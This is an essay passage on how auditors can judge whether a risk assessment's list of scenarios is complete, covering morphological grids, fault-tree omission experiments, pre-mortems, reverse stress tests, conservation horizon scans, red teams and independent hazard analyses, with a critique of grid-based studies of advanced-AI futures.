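None of the five parameters describes what is in the water, which could be clean or could carry sewage, heating oil or chemicals from a factory upstream. The planner who forgot this still has a grid with no empty spaces, and her 16 scenarios still cover 100% of its pairs.

Suppose someone later adds the contents of the water as a sixth parameter with four values, bringing the grid to 240 pairs. If the water is implicitly clean in all 16 scenarios, they contain the original 160 pairs plus the 20 that match clean water with each of the other parameters' values. That makes 180 of 240, or 75%, which looks respectable even though the plan includes no contaminated floods. The auditor can calculate this figure only after somebody has thought of the parameter.

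A missing value is somewhat easier to deal with than a missing parameter. When none of a parameter's values fits, Ritchey's software requires the analysts to add one such as "None of the above". Groundwater, which the planner also forgot, would then at least be covered by that entry under "source of water". But the entry doesn't identify what is missing, and it only helps with parameters already in the grid.

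Analysts are probably most likely to notice a missing parameter while discussing whether two values can occur together. If the answer is "it depends", whatever it depends on may belong in the grid. Ritchey expects the group to find vague concepts during the first round of judgements and go back to redesign the parameters, and he calls the process a "garbage detector". The process can't help if everyone in the group makes the same assumption.

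*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, criticises scenario analysis for giving no guidance on how to choose and combine the forces that drive a scenario. Morphological analysis provides a good way to combine the forces, but choosing them still depends on what the participants know.

### Dividing the same system several ways

Yacov Haimes's hierarchical holographic modelling (HHM) makes an analysis depend less on any one way of dividing a system into parts. Analysts divide the same system several times, on a different principle each time, and look for failures in every version. The town could divide its flood defences by place, by the organisation responsible and by the stage of the emergency. Dividing by place draws attention to the telephone exchange in the lowest street, while dividing by organisation draws attention to a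 sluice gate that the council and the water company each expect the other to close.

*Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling (HHM) into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (2001), a conference paper, explains how such a diagram yields scenarios. The analyst reads the diagram as a description of success, in which each box represents something that has to happen. Each box then also represents all the scenarios in which that thing fails to happen. According to the paper, the boxes together represent a complete set of risk scenarios.

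This follows only if the boxes include everything that success requires. Suppose the diagram lists electricity, staff, dry wards and an open road as the conditions for keeping the hospital running. If the flood contaminates the mains water, the hospital may have to close even though all four conditions are met. The set of scenarios is complete relative to the diagram, just as the planner's 16 scenarios were complete relative to her grid. HHM improves the chance of catching the omission, because a condition missing from a map of the town may appear on a list of what each utility supplies.

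Using several divisions also exposes disagreements. Different methods produce different scenario sets, so a team that uses only one can miss a scenario that would have changed its decision. The town's planner would have moved the emergency radio out of the basement if she had classified floods the way the hydrologist did. Kaplan and colleagues, however, considered the differences between scenario sets no problem in practice.

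### Global catastrophes

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) presents a grid for catastrophes that could kill a significant portion of the human population. It describes each scenario by the critical system it damages, the mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. For example, an asteroid strike becomes a global catastrophe if nobody can deflect the asteroid, dust spreads through the atmosphere, and the loss of sunlight damages the food supply.

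They placed eight familiar scenarios, including a natural pandemic, a nuclear war and weaponised AI, in a table of critical systems against spread mechanisms. The table showed a link that a plain list would not have shown, which is that an asteroid, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war could all cause mass starvation by blocking sunlight. Ways of producing food without sunlight may therefore deserve more attention than any one of the three would suggest.

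This helps set priorities, but the table didn't add a ninth scenario. Avin and colleagues suggest that researchers could explore its neglected parts to look for unknown risks, though they concede that even an exhaustive search would not rule out surprises. The search would also need a consistency check, which they didn't carry out. A blank cell in their table means that none of the eight scenarios is likely to damage that system in that way, but the combination might be either impossible or unstudied.

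The table omits the third dimension, failures of prevention, because it would split each scenario into many finer ones. As a result, a pandemic that escapes from a laboratory and one that spreads because a government failed to monitor animal diseases occupy the same cells, although they call for different precautions.

### AI futures

*Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applies morphological analysis to the development of advanced AI. Its grid has 14 dimensions, such as how fast capabilities grow, who develops the technology and how strong international governance is, each with three or four conditions. The paper gives the total as 47 conditions, but its printed multiplication implies 46. The grid allows 15,116,544 combinations, which the paper describes as "quite comprehensive and exhaustive".

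They asked experts to rate each condition separately and received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact. They then scored each pair of conditions by averaging the two ratings, used an algorithm to sort the pairs into four clusters, and wrote four futures from the clusters. In the first, AI develops slowly and many people have access to it. In the second, large companies compete while the technology develops faster than institutions can adapt. In the third, a network of interacting AI agents spreads widely. In the fourth, a single company or government makes a sudden leap in capability during an arms race.

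Averaging the scores of individual conditions defeats most of the purpose of a grid, because experts who rate conditions one at a time never say whether two of them would be worse together than apart. It also gives odd likelihoods. Human-level AI scored 0.51 and a competitive race to develop it scored 0.55, so the pair received 0.53. If these scores are probabilities, the pair's score can't be higher than 0.51, because two things can't be more likely to happen together than the less likely of them is to happen.

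It is also unclear what the consistency check removed. Kilian and colleagues' example of an inconsistent pair is a parameter paired with itself. They report 1,120 pairs left after the check, but fourteen dimensions of the sizes they list can form only 981 pairs across different dimensions. These details come from the 2022 preprint, which they revised before it appeared in the journal *Futures* in 2023.

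The four futures are a small selection from the grid, which may itself be close to exhaustive for the dimensions it uses. A future with one condition from each dimension contains 91 pairs of conditions, so four futures contain at most 364 of the 981 pairs, or 37%. The true share is lower because two of the futures have the same timeline, region and form of competition, so some pairs repeat. None of the four has advanced AI emerging first in Africa or Latin America, although the grid includes that possibility. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge a strong Western bias in their sample of experts.

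The study found few new scenarios that a well-read analyst would have missed. Kilian and colleagues modelled the network of agents closely on a proposal Eric Drexler published in 2019, and the sudden leap is the standard scenario in earlier writing on AI risk. The parts most likely to be new are some unusual details. In the future with competing companies, for instance, safety standards hold up fairly well despite the rivalry, and physical or simulated bodies for AI drive the progress. Kilian and colleagues say similar scenarios seldom include such conditions.

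Kilian's later paper, *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024), examines structural risks, which arise from the way AI and society shape each other. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes six catastrophic risks using seven dimensions, including intent, competency and reach, and traces how each risk could lead to harm. It selected three of the six partly because they represent distinct combinations of the dimensions, a sensible step towards representative completeness. But even two values per dimension would give 128 combinations, and six risks could fill at most six of them.

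Comparing the grids shows what each one leaves out. None of Kilian and colleagues' 14 dimensions describes what an AI system damages or how the damage spreads, so an attack on the food supply and an attack on hospitals would be classified the same way. Avin and colleagues' table has both dimensions but treats weaponised AI as a single scenario. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed the assumptions behind predictions of existential risk from AI and found that they rarely cover infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Kilian and colleagues included corporate monopoly but have no dimension for the data centres and electricity that AI needs.

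Analysts can look through existing collections of hazards for parameters they left out. Wisakanto and colleagues, who consider it intractable to list every possible harm from AI, suggest using the AI Risk Repository this way to prompt ideas for their own categories. This check would catch a parameter that one team forgot, but not one that the whole field has overlooked.

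## Pre-mortems and horizon scanning

Guide words, trees and grids all depend on someone noticing a missing branch or parameter. People are bad at this, even with a machine they use every day.

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when causes are missing from a list, using a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six branches for specific causes (the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of college students saw the full tree, while two other groups saw trees with three of the six specific branches removed. The instructions told everyone that the categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. The students then estimated how many of every 100 failures to start belonged to each branch. The researchers later repeated the exercise with professional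 mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

If people allow for what is missing, the share they give to "other" should grow to include the removed branches. Students who saw the full tree gave 39.0% of failures to starting, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "other". With those three branches gone, "other" should therefore have received 46.8%. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results:

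| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

On the first pruned tree, the students moved only 6.2 of the missing 39.0 percentage points (16%) to "other" and spread the rest over the remaining branches.

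The mechanics moved 15.5 of 38.1 points, or 41%, so they missed more than half of what had been left out of a tree about their own trade. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as the students, which is slightly harsh, though the groups are too small to put much weight on the difference. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still failed to adjust completely. An auditor should therefore prefer experts but not expect them to notice everything.

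Kaplan and Garrick wanted analysts to put a probability on the "other" category, and this experiment tests almost directly whether people can. The participants underestimated it by a factor of two to three.

The students may not have forgotten the missing causes. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tried to separate three explanations. Roughly, the missing causes may not come to mind (availability), the remaining branches may be vague enough to absorb them (ambiguity), or readers may trust whoever drew the tree to have included what matters (credibility). In a case of ambiguity, a student might remember that a starter motor can break but count it as a battery problem.

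In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree judged that a car was less likely overall to fail to start. Misplacing failures can't explain this, because it wouldn't change the total. So an incomplete list lowers the calculated risk and also makes the whole system seem safer to its readers.

Experience creates a similar problem. People tend to judge an event as likely if they can easily recall or imagine an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Slovic and colleagues cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that managers of flood-plain property treated recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they needed to worry about. If the worst flood anyone in the riverside town remembers reached the hospital car park, the town's planner may never consider one that reaches the wards.

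One remedy is a checklist of things people commonly forget. Slovic and colleagues offer a short one for technical experts, which includes human error, single events that disable several safeguards at once, and the way people respond to safety measures. Levees, for instance, make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain. Each flood then does more damage, and the average yearly loss can end up higher than before. Fischhoff, in *Risk*, a guide he wrote for a committee of the US National Research Council, says such aids help people use what they already know and admit what they are leaving out, but don't create knowledge.

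### Assuming the plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the pre-mortem to draw out what people know but haven't said. The leader asks a team to imagine that its plan has gone ahead and failed badly, and each person writes down why. Working alone keeps the first speaker from steering everyone else. The Uncertainty Project, which publishes guides to decision-making, describes the next steps. The members read their reasons aloud while someone records them, and nobody may object or discuss. The team then clarifies the reasons, groups them into themes and decides which need a fix. It can also estimate how likely each reason is.

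Suppose the riverside town holds a pre-mortem on its flood plan. The planner tells a nurse, an electrician and a caretaker that it is next February, the river has flooded the hospital, and three patients have died. The nurse writes that most of the night staff live across the river and the bridge was closed. The electrician writes that the emergency generator was on the roof but its fuel pump was in the basement. The caretaker writes that a contractor had taken the flood gate away for repainting.

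The nurse's reason fits into the planner's grid, which had a value for a closed bridge, but the grid had no parameter for the fuel pump or the flood gate. People who work in the building could have mentioned both at any time, but nothing in the grid prompted anyone to ask. The exercise also makes such problems easier to raise, because nobody has to argue that the plan will fail.

Advocates of pre-mortems often quote a 30% improvement. Collins, in *The premortem*, reproduces Klein's version of the claim. Klein says a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for its outcome. This is hard to take at face value, because researchers can't know whether a reason is correct until they see what happens and why. *Back to the Future: Temporal Perspective in the Explanation of Events*,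 the 1989 paper, suggests by its title a study of how people explain events rather than how well they foresee them. If participants wrote down 30% more reasons, the technique makes lists longer, but the extra reasons may or may not include the ones that matter. The figure would be evidence about coverage only if the study had scored the reasons against real outcomes, and Klein's sentence doesn't explain how the study scored them.

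In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins measured how a pre-mortem affects confidence in a plan. According to Collins's summary, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. Some held a pre-mortem, while others used methods such as listing pros and cons or only cons. The pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list.

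Lowering a team's confidence in its plan is useful only if the team was overconfident. The experiment doesn't show that the students found the plan's real weaknesses. After they proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group, perhaps because it had fallen furthest there. The same thing may also have happened as in the car experiment, with students feeling reassured once every problem on the list had a solution, although the solutions did nothing about problems that weren't on it.

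Evidence from real projects is thinner. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams with 68 members through a year-long project to make a video game. Each team held a pre-mortem early on. The teams listed an average of 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent them. Most of the reasons concerned executing the design, communication within the team, and games that were too complicated. Yet few teams simplified their designs, which suggests that a team can identify a risk and a way to prevent it without changing its plan.

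The number 17.8 is a count of what the teams thought of. To measure coverage, someone would have to record what went wrong during the year and check how much of it the teams had written down.

EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 pre-mortems from almost eight years of projects at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina, and strongly endorsed the technique. A review covering that many years could in principle compare predicted problems with real ones, which would be far more informative than a laboratory test of confidence. But the reviewers were practitioners recommending the technique to other practitioners, so an outside assessment would be more convincing.

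### Starting from insolvency

Banks use a more numerical version of the same idea. An ordinary stress test begins with a bad event, such as a recession in which house prices fall by a third, and analysts work out what the bank would lose. If the bank survives, it may be sound, or the recession may have been too mild. A reverse stress test begins by assuming the bank is insolvent, and analysts work backwards to find what could have caused the insolvency. Bank supervisors in Britain and elsewhere began to require reverse stress tests after the 2008 financial crisis.

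Take a bank with £60 billion of mortgages, £30 billion of loans to businesses and £10 billion of bonds. It has £6 billion of capital, the cushion that absorbs losses. If it loses a fraction m of the mortgages, b of the business loans and g of the bonds, its capital runs out when

60m + 30b + 10g = 6

Losing 10% of the mortgages would be enough, as would losing 20% of the business loans, or 5% of the mortgages and 10% of the business loans. The analysts then look for events that could cause such losses. For example, the closure of a large factory might cause the combined loss, because its workers couldn't pay their mortgages and its suppliers couldn't repay their loans.

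Every scenario found this way is severe enough to matter, because the analysts set the severity first. The arithmetic also gives them combinations they might not have thought of. Testing the mortgages alone at a 5% loss would have left the bank with half its capital, and so would testing the business loans alone at 10%.

However, the equation has infinitely many solutions, and the analysts still have to imagine events that fit them. It also covers only losses on the bank's assets. A bank can fail because its depositors all want their money on the same day and it can't sell its assets fast enough. No values of m, b and g describe that, because the equation is missing a parameter, as the planner's grid was.

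The method is easy to apply to other problems. The town's planner could start with 20 centimetres of water in the fire station basement and ask how it got there. The planner is more likely to think of groundwater or a burst water main this way than by asking what the river might do. The method also suits an auditor interested in decision completeness, since she can start from the outcome that would reverse the decision and ignore scenarios too small to produce it. As with a fault tree, though, somebody has to choose the outcome, and a planner who starts from water in the basement won't learn about a fire engine trapped behind a flooded road.

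### Scanning the horizon

A pre-mortem draws on what its participants know, and it usually concerns an existing plan. Horizon scanning looks outside the organisation for early signs of change. Its best-documented example is an annual scan of threats and opportunities for wildlife conservation, organised by William Sutherland, a zoologist at the University of Cambridge. Sutherland first heard the term from a colleague, soon after being struck by President George Bush's announcement of a biofuels programme (Sutherland and Ockendon, 2019, *Conservation issues on the horizon*). The purpose is to identify issues early enough for research on them to inform policy (Sutherland, Clout and colleagues, *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*).

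*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues) reports that the seventeenth scan used a modified Delphi technique, in which experts score items separately, discuss them and then score them again.

The 26 participants first gathered signals from their own research and by canvassing their contacts by email, on social media and in conversation. They consulted about 700 people in total. Each participant then submitted two to five issues, for a total of 96.

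The organisers then removed six issues about current changes in funding as out of scope and merged duplicates, leaving 88. Each participant confidentially scored all 88 from 1 to 1,000 on novelty and likely impact over the next five to ten years. The organisers randomly gave each participant one of three differently ordered lists, so that tiredness would not always count against the same issues. After the first round, they dropped one issue that raised ethical concerns and one that an earlier scan had covered. They also identified three issues as too well known because more than 55% of participants had heard of them. Participants could argue to keep such issues, and they kept one this way. Thirty-five issues remained for discussion.

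Before the workshop, participants each examined four or five issues that someone else had submitted. They then debated all 35 and scored each one again after its discussion. The published scan contains the 15 issues with the highest median ranks.

One of the 15 came from the war in Ukraine. Both armies fly drones that trail fibre-optic cable, because an enemy cannot jam a signal sent through a cable. Each drone typically trails 5 to 20 kilometres of cable, which the operators usually abandon. There may be 2,900 kilometres of abandoned cable for every kilometre of the front line, enough to kill birds and livestock and to stop wild animals from moving around.

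A risk analyst still has to turn this issue into a scenario. She might suppose that a power company starts using these drones to inspect lines across a wetland. Its crews leave the cable behind, the cable builds up for several years on the route that wading birds take to their feeding grounds, and a small breeding population collapses. The analyst can then ask how likely each step is and which steps somebody could prevent, and choose an early sign to watch for, such as the first civilian company to buy the drones in large numbers.

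Organisations can agree on such signs in advance. *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review* describes a trial in which conservation organisations scored 15 issues for urgency and impact and named the triggers that would change their scores. For eight of the issues, a substantial proportion of the organisations raised their response after seeing the others' responses. Either they had underrated those issues or they were following the crowd, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

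The British Ecological Society's *Looking to the Future for Emerging Threats and Opportunities* reports that the organisers of the first conservation scan wanted issues few conservationists had heard of and never meant the list to be exhaustive. That is sensible if the readers already know about deforestation. An auditor who borrows the method for a risk assessment needs to remove the novelty filter, because a well-known hazard can still be missing from a particular list. A scan with a 55% rule would probably exclude groundwater, because every hydrologist knows about it, and would probably also exclude the accidents that Garrick wanted added to nuclear assessments, such as sabotage. The auditor should also ask for all 96 submissions, since 81 of them didn't reach the published list of 15.

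### Checking old scans against events

One advantage of horizon scans over most searches for scenarios is that they leave a dated list, which anyone can check against what happened ten years later.

Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten years on*, went back to the 15 topics from the first conservation scan, which took place in 2009. They followed each topic through the scientific literature and the news media:

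| What happened by 2019 | Topics |
|---|---|
| Widespread attention and effects | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

The five most successful choices included microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. The scan had 11 hits out of 15 (73%) if a moderate effect counts as a hit, and five (33%) if only widespread effects count.

Either figure is respectable for topics that the organisers had picked partly because they were obscure. But eight of the nine people who wrote the review had also written the original scan, so they are unlikely to have been entirely impartial. Articles and news stories also partly measure attention, which the scan itself may have helped create. The review found that conservation organisations had become more aware of most of the issues since 2009, and raising awareness was one of the reasons for publishing the list.

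For an auditor, the more serious limitation is that these percentages give only the share of listed issues that turned out to matter. They don't measure coverage, which is the share of the issues that mattered that were on the list. If 20 little-known issues in 2009 went on to have at least a moderate effect, the scan's 11 hits would give it 55% coverage. If there were 110 such issues, its coverage would be only 10%, but the table would look the same.

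To count the misses, somebody would have to list the decade's important developments without looking at the scan, then remove those already well known in 2009. This is difficult in conservation, where people disagree about what counts as an issue. It is easier in medicine, where health agencies scan for new drugs they may soon have to pay for. Regulators publish lists of the drugs they approve, so a researcher can count how many of the approvals in a five-year period an earlier scan had listed, and how many of the drugs it listed never reached patients. There is no comparable list for catastrophes, and the most serious ones are so rare that a five-year period will usually contain none.

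Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) reports that the organisers, after looking back at the 2016 scan, argued that prediction is not the main value of the exercise. The scan did have one striking success. Sutherland and colleagues had listed artificial superintelligence, which they note has since developed rapidly.

The idea was new to conservationists in 2016, although Nick Bostrom had published a well-known book on the subject two years earlier. Much of what a scan adds to a list is probably knowledge that one profession already has and another needs, so it matters who is consulted. Somewhat more than 10% of the roughly 700 people consulted for the 2026 scan came from outside Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan, although most of the world's people live outside those places.

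### Searches that always find something

A pre-mortem or a horizon scan is a poor test of whether a finished list is complete, because both methods are designed to produce items whether or not much is missing. The leader of a pre-mortem asks everyone for reasons the plan failed, and people supply them whether the plan is terrible or excellent. The conservation scan published 15 issues in both its first and seventeenth years because the organisers take the 15 with the highest ranks, so the length of its list doesn't indicate how many dangers there are.

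An auditor can learn more by comparing what people produce with what the list already contains. Suppose the town's pre-mortem yields 20 different reasons for the hospital flood and the plan already covers 16 of them, or 80% of that reference set. The planner adds the other four. A year later, a new group produces 20 reasons and the plan covers 19 of them, so coverage has risen to 95%.

Part of that rise is real, because the plan now has four more scenarios. But if the second group also works at the hospital, much of the rise may only reflect worries the two groups share. Fischhoff recommends consulting several experts with backgrounds as different as possible, but warns that the available experts may all have the same limits of perspective.

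Seeded omissions would help the auditor interpret the 95%. She could remove the ice jam and the dam failure from the copy of the plan that the group sees. If the group identifies both, she has some reason to trust it to notice similar kinds of floods. She learns much less about whether it would notice groundwater flooding, because she can only remove scenarios that somebody has already thought of.

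## Red teams and independent parallel analyses

People who work in the same hospital tend to worry about the same disasters, so an auditor may want to bring in outsiders. Organisations often call these outsiders a red team, but they use the term for several different jobs.

Some red teams criticise an existing analysis. A team reviewing the town's flood plan might point out that the evacuation depends on a bridge that closes in high water. Critics are good at finding faults in the plan's scenarios, but they are less likely to notice a missing one because they start from the plan's list. In the car experiment, mechanics missed more than half of what the researchers had removed from the mechanics' list.

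Other red teams play an opponent. Hired saboteurs might try to open the town's sluice gate at night. If they succeed by a route that isn't in the plan, they have proved an omission, and nobody can dismiss it as far-fetched. But one successful route doesn't show how many others exist, and a failed attempt may only mean that the saboteurs weren't good enough. Nor can anyone play the part of groundwater. (AI developers mostly use "red team" in this sense, for people or programs that try to make a model misbehave.)

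In a parallel analysis, a second team searches for scenarios without seeing the first team's results. The new team gets maps, drawings and maintenance records, but not the plan. The auditor can then compare the two teams' lists, a comparison that neither critics nor saboteurs can provide. Any scenario that appears only on the new list may be an omission from the old one, and the auditor can use the overlap between the lists to start estimating how many scenarios both teams missed.

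The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review for the US Secretary of Defense, counts surrogate adversaries, devil's advocates and boards of independent advisers as red teams. None of these has to draw up a new list of scenarios. The example in the review that comes closest is a commission on missile threats that Donald Rumsfeld chaired in 1998, which the Board classes as a devil's advocate. The commission examined the same data as the intelligence agencies, but identified other paths that adversaries might take and came to different conclusions. An auditor who hears that a red team has reviewed a scenario set therefore still has to ask whether anybody searched for scenarios again from the beginning.

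### What makes a second team independent

Two teams can differ in their people, their information, the way they divide the system, their employer and their incentives. They can be independent in one of these respects but not in the others.

People on different teams remember different events, though graduates of the same course may remember much the same ones. If both teams sort floods by where the water comes from, they will struggle to notice a flood that is dangerous because the water is contaminated. A team from the planner's own office may hesitate to point out gaps that would embarrass her. An outside consultancy has no such loyalty, but it still has a reason not to find too many gaps if it hopes for next year's contract. Paying it for each new scenario would instead encourage a long list of trivial ones.

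Shared information is the easiest weakness to overlook. Suppose the council hires two consultancies that have never met and sends both the same briefing on flood threats from the river, the rain, the sea and the dam. Without the briefing, each would have had a 50% chance of thinking of groundwater, so both would have missed it 25% of the time. The briefing focuses their attention on the four named threats and reduces each firm's chance to 10%, so both miss groundwater 81% of the time. It also makes their lists more alike, and the council takes the close agreement between two separate firms as a sign that little is missing.

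Some organisations deliberately vary what their teams know. After a panel worried in 1992 that the US missile defence programme was neglecting simple countermeasures, the programme set up a series of projects for beginners. Each had about half a dozen young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees, who received no classified information about the defences. They designed countermeasures using commercial electronics and standard machine tools, and several of the countermeasures were good enough to demonstrate in flight tests. A separate team of British citizens studied the American system from unclassified and foreign sources, without contact with its builders.

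But a team that knows too little about a system can miss its weaknesses. The US Navy has run a programme to find weaknesses in its missile submarines since the early 1970s, and the Defense Science Board considers access to the submarines' details vital to that work. An outsider who hasn't seen the hospital's drawings can't discover that the generator's fuel pump is in the basement. For a parallel analysis, a sensible compromise is to share the facts about the system and withhold the first team's list, categories and assumptions.

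### Deciding whether two entries match

An auditor has to decide which entries in two lists mean the same thing before counting how many they share. *Measuring Hazard Identification*, by Caseley, Guerra and Froome, describes how this was done when two companies competed to supply the British Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle, and each kept a hazard log. An independent safety auditor compared the logs halfway through the competition, and a different auditor, who hadn't seen the first comparison, compared them again at the end.

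Some entries differed only in phrasing and were easy to match, but others needed judgement. One company wrote "Exposure to excessive noise" and the other "High audible noise level". These counted as the same hazard, although the second phrase could also cover an enemy hearing the vehicle, which is a different scenario. Entries at different levels of detail were the hardest to match. For example, one company listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals, where the other wrote only "Human error".

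The treatment of such entries can change the result a lot. Imagine two lists of ten hazards each. Five hazards match easily. One team also has three entries about human factors, the other has a single "human error", and the remaining entries match nothing. Agreement here means the share of all the hazards found that appear on both lists:

| How the auditor treats "human error" | On both lists | In total | Agreement |
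|---|---|---|---|
| Too vague to match anything | 5 | 15 | 33% |
| Matches the three entries, merged into one | 6 | 12 | 50% |
| Splits into three, each with a match | 8 | 14 | 57% |

The teams did the same work in all three rows. Splitting gives the most favorable figure because it counts three hazards for a team that may have thought of only one, or of no specific hazard.

An auditor should therefore fix the level of detail before she sees either list. She can require every entry to name a starting cause and a harmful outcome, a rule that would have separated the deafened operator from the alerted enemy. She can also ask each team to clarify its vague entries, but only before the teams see each other's work. If two people then match the lists separately and get different results, she can report the overlap between the lists as a range.

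### How far independent analysts agree

The two defence companies were about as comparable as real competitors can be. They worked from the same requirements and the same safety standard, and both used HAZOP together with checklists and past experience. They recorded 344 and 350 hours on the early safety tasks that included hazard identification. These are the auditors' counts, with the percentages worked out from them:

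| Stage | Company 1 | Company 2 | Both | Either | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, with optional features | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 34% |
| Halfway, without them | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 39% |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 76% |

Caseley and colleagues suggest that agreement rose because the analyses had matured. This is plausible, since the second company's list grew from 33 hazards to 41. But the second auditor may also have been more willing to match entries, and we can't separate the two effects because each stage had a different auditor. Some of the remaining disagreement arose because the companies had designed different equipment.

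Some of the unmatched hazards were ordinary. Only one company listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation. Both companies had experienced safety engineers, so an auditor shouldn't assume that competent teams miss only exotic hazards. The Ministry told the winning company about some of its potential omissions.

Even when both companies identified the same hazard, they sometimes disagreed about its severity. They gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 hazards they shared, but for two hazards one company's rating was "negligible" and the other's was "catastrophic". The differences usually had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials, but in those cases the two entries describe different scenarios for the same hazard.

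In *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, written for a doctorate awarded in 1985, Suokas had analysts examine the same object separately, using either HAZOP or work safety analysis. He compared their results for hazards, for deviations (events that could lead to an accident) and for determining factors (lasting weaknesses in safety). Caseley and colleagues report that in one of three HAZOP studies, agreement on hazards reached 100%. Agreement fell to as low as 50% once deviations and determining factors were included. A scenario is a sequence of events, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to scenario lists. Two analysts may agree that a chlorine tank is dangerous and still think of different ways for the chlorine to escape.

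These percentages measure something different from those in the tables. Suokas divided the number of items one analyst or team found by the number that anyone in the experiment found. By that measure, the defence companies scored 87% and 89% at the end, although only 76% of the hazards were on both lists. Two analysts can also score 50% each without agreeing on anything. If each finds ten hazards and they have none in common, each has found half of the 20. An analyst who finds ten of a colleague's 20 hazards and nothing else also scores 50%.

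More experienced analysts did not reliably find more hazards. In one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced practitioner found the fewest. Suokas traced many of the omissions to the search procedures, which worked more like rules of thumb than an algorithm that gives everyone the same answer.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

European researchers have run the largest comparisons of independent analyses, using chemical plants. In the first, around 1990, teams analysed the same plant and got widely different results, but the organisers couldn't identify what caused the differences. A second project, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 and compared the teams' work at each stage. Seven organisations from six countries, including a British regulator, an Italian university and several research institutes, assessed a store for ammonia, a toxic gas. The store had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000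 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, and facilities for unloading ships and trucks.

CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes the teams as working independently. They had different employers and used different methods. One used HAZOP, another asked structured "what if" questions, another worked backwards from a leak to its causes, and others relied on checklists. But their information was much less independent. According to the project's final report, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002), there was only one site visit. All the teams received the same documents and the same answers to questions, and they adopted common assumptions.

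The project's scope excluded detailed analysis of human and managerial factors. This made sense for a study of uncertainty in calculations, but it means that all seven teams could agree perfectly and still share a large omission. In the 1988 Finnish study, the standard methods did worst on management.

*ASSURANCE* (Hourtolou, 2002), an account by one of the participating institutes, gives the scenarios that the teams chose for the plant's refrigerated tank and ship terminal. Only two of the 17 scenarios, both breaks in large pipes, appear on all seven lists. A ruptured heat exchanger in the cooling system appears on two.

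Requiring all seven teams to list a scenario is a strict test. If each had an 80% chance of listing it, all seven would do so only 21% of the time. A more serious problem is that the teams had already discarded the scenarios they considered unimportant, each by its own rule. One team dropped leaks of less than 4 kilograms a second, while another kept every accident with serious effects beyond the site, however improbable. Hourtolou attributes the differences mainly to these rules, so most of the gaps may be scenarios that a team found and then rejected.

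Two teams could think of the same accident and still end up with different lists because they disagree about its probability. One team, for example, excluded accidents rarer than once in a billion years. It later estimated that a ship's tank would rupture about once in 1.6 billion years (6.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year), which is rare enough to be excluded under its rule. Another team estimated about once in 17,500 years (5.7 × 10⁻⁵ a year). An auditor who wants to compare searches should ask for the unscreened lists and the reason for each deletion.

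Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the selected scenarios differed substantially in detail but that every team identified the most important hazardous events. However, the participants themselves decided which events were important, after seeing one another's results. They readily agreed on 11 reference scenarios for the next stage, including the rupture of a ship's tank, which only four of the seven teams had listed. Either the other three teams had identified the rupture and screened it out, or "the most important events" do not include all 11 scenarios.

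### What red teams achieve in practice

The main argument for red teams is that people inside an organisation come to share assumptions and stop noticing them. The Defense Science Board recommends red teams to guard against the "social comfort" of accepted assumptions and the complacency that follows success. Its best example is the Navy's submarine programme, whose analysts asked what the laws of physics would allow an enemy to do, whereas conventional intelligence assessments mostly extrapolated from past observations. An analyst who works from physical limits can find scenarios that a list based on past events would leave out.

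The Board's evidence is mainly examples, with no count of how many threats any team found or missed. The US Air Force's red team judged itself successful when its data changed a development plan or a purchase. This is a reasonable test of influence, but a team could pass it while overlooking most threats. The Board strongly favoured expanding red teams but described the Defense Department's record with them as "mixed at best".

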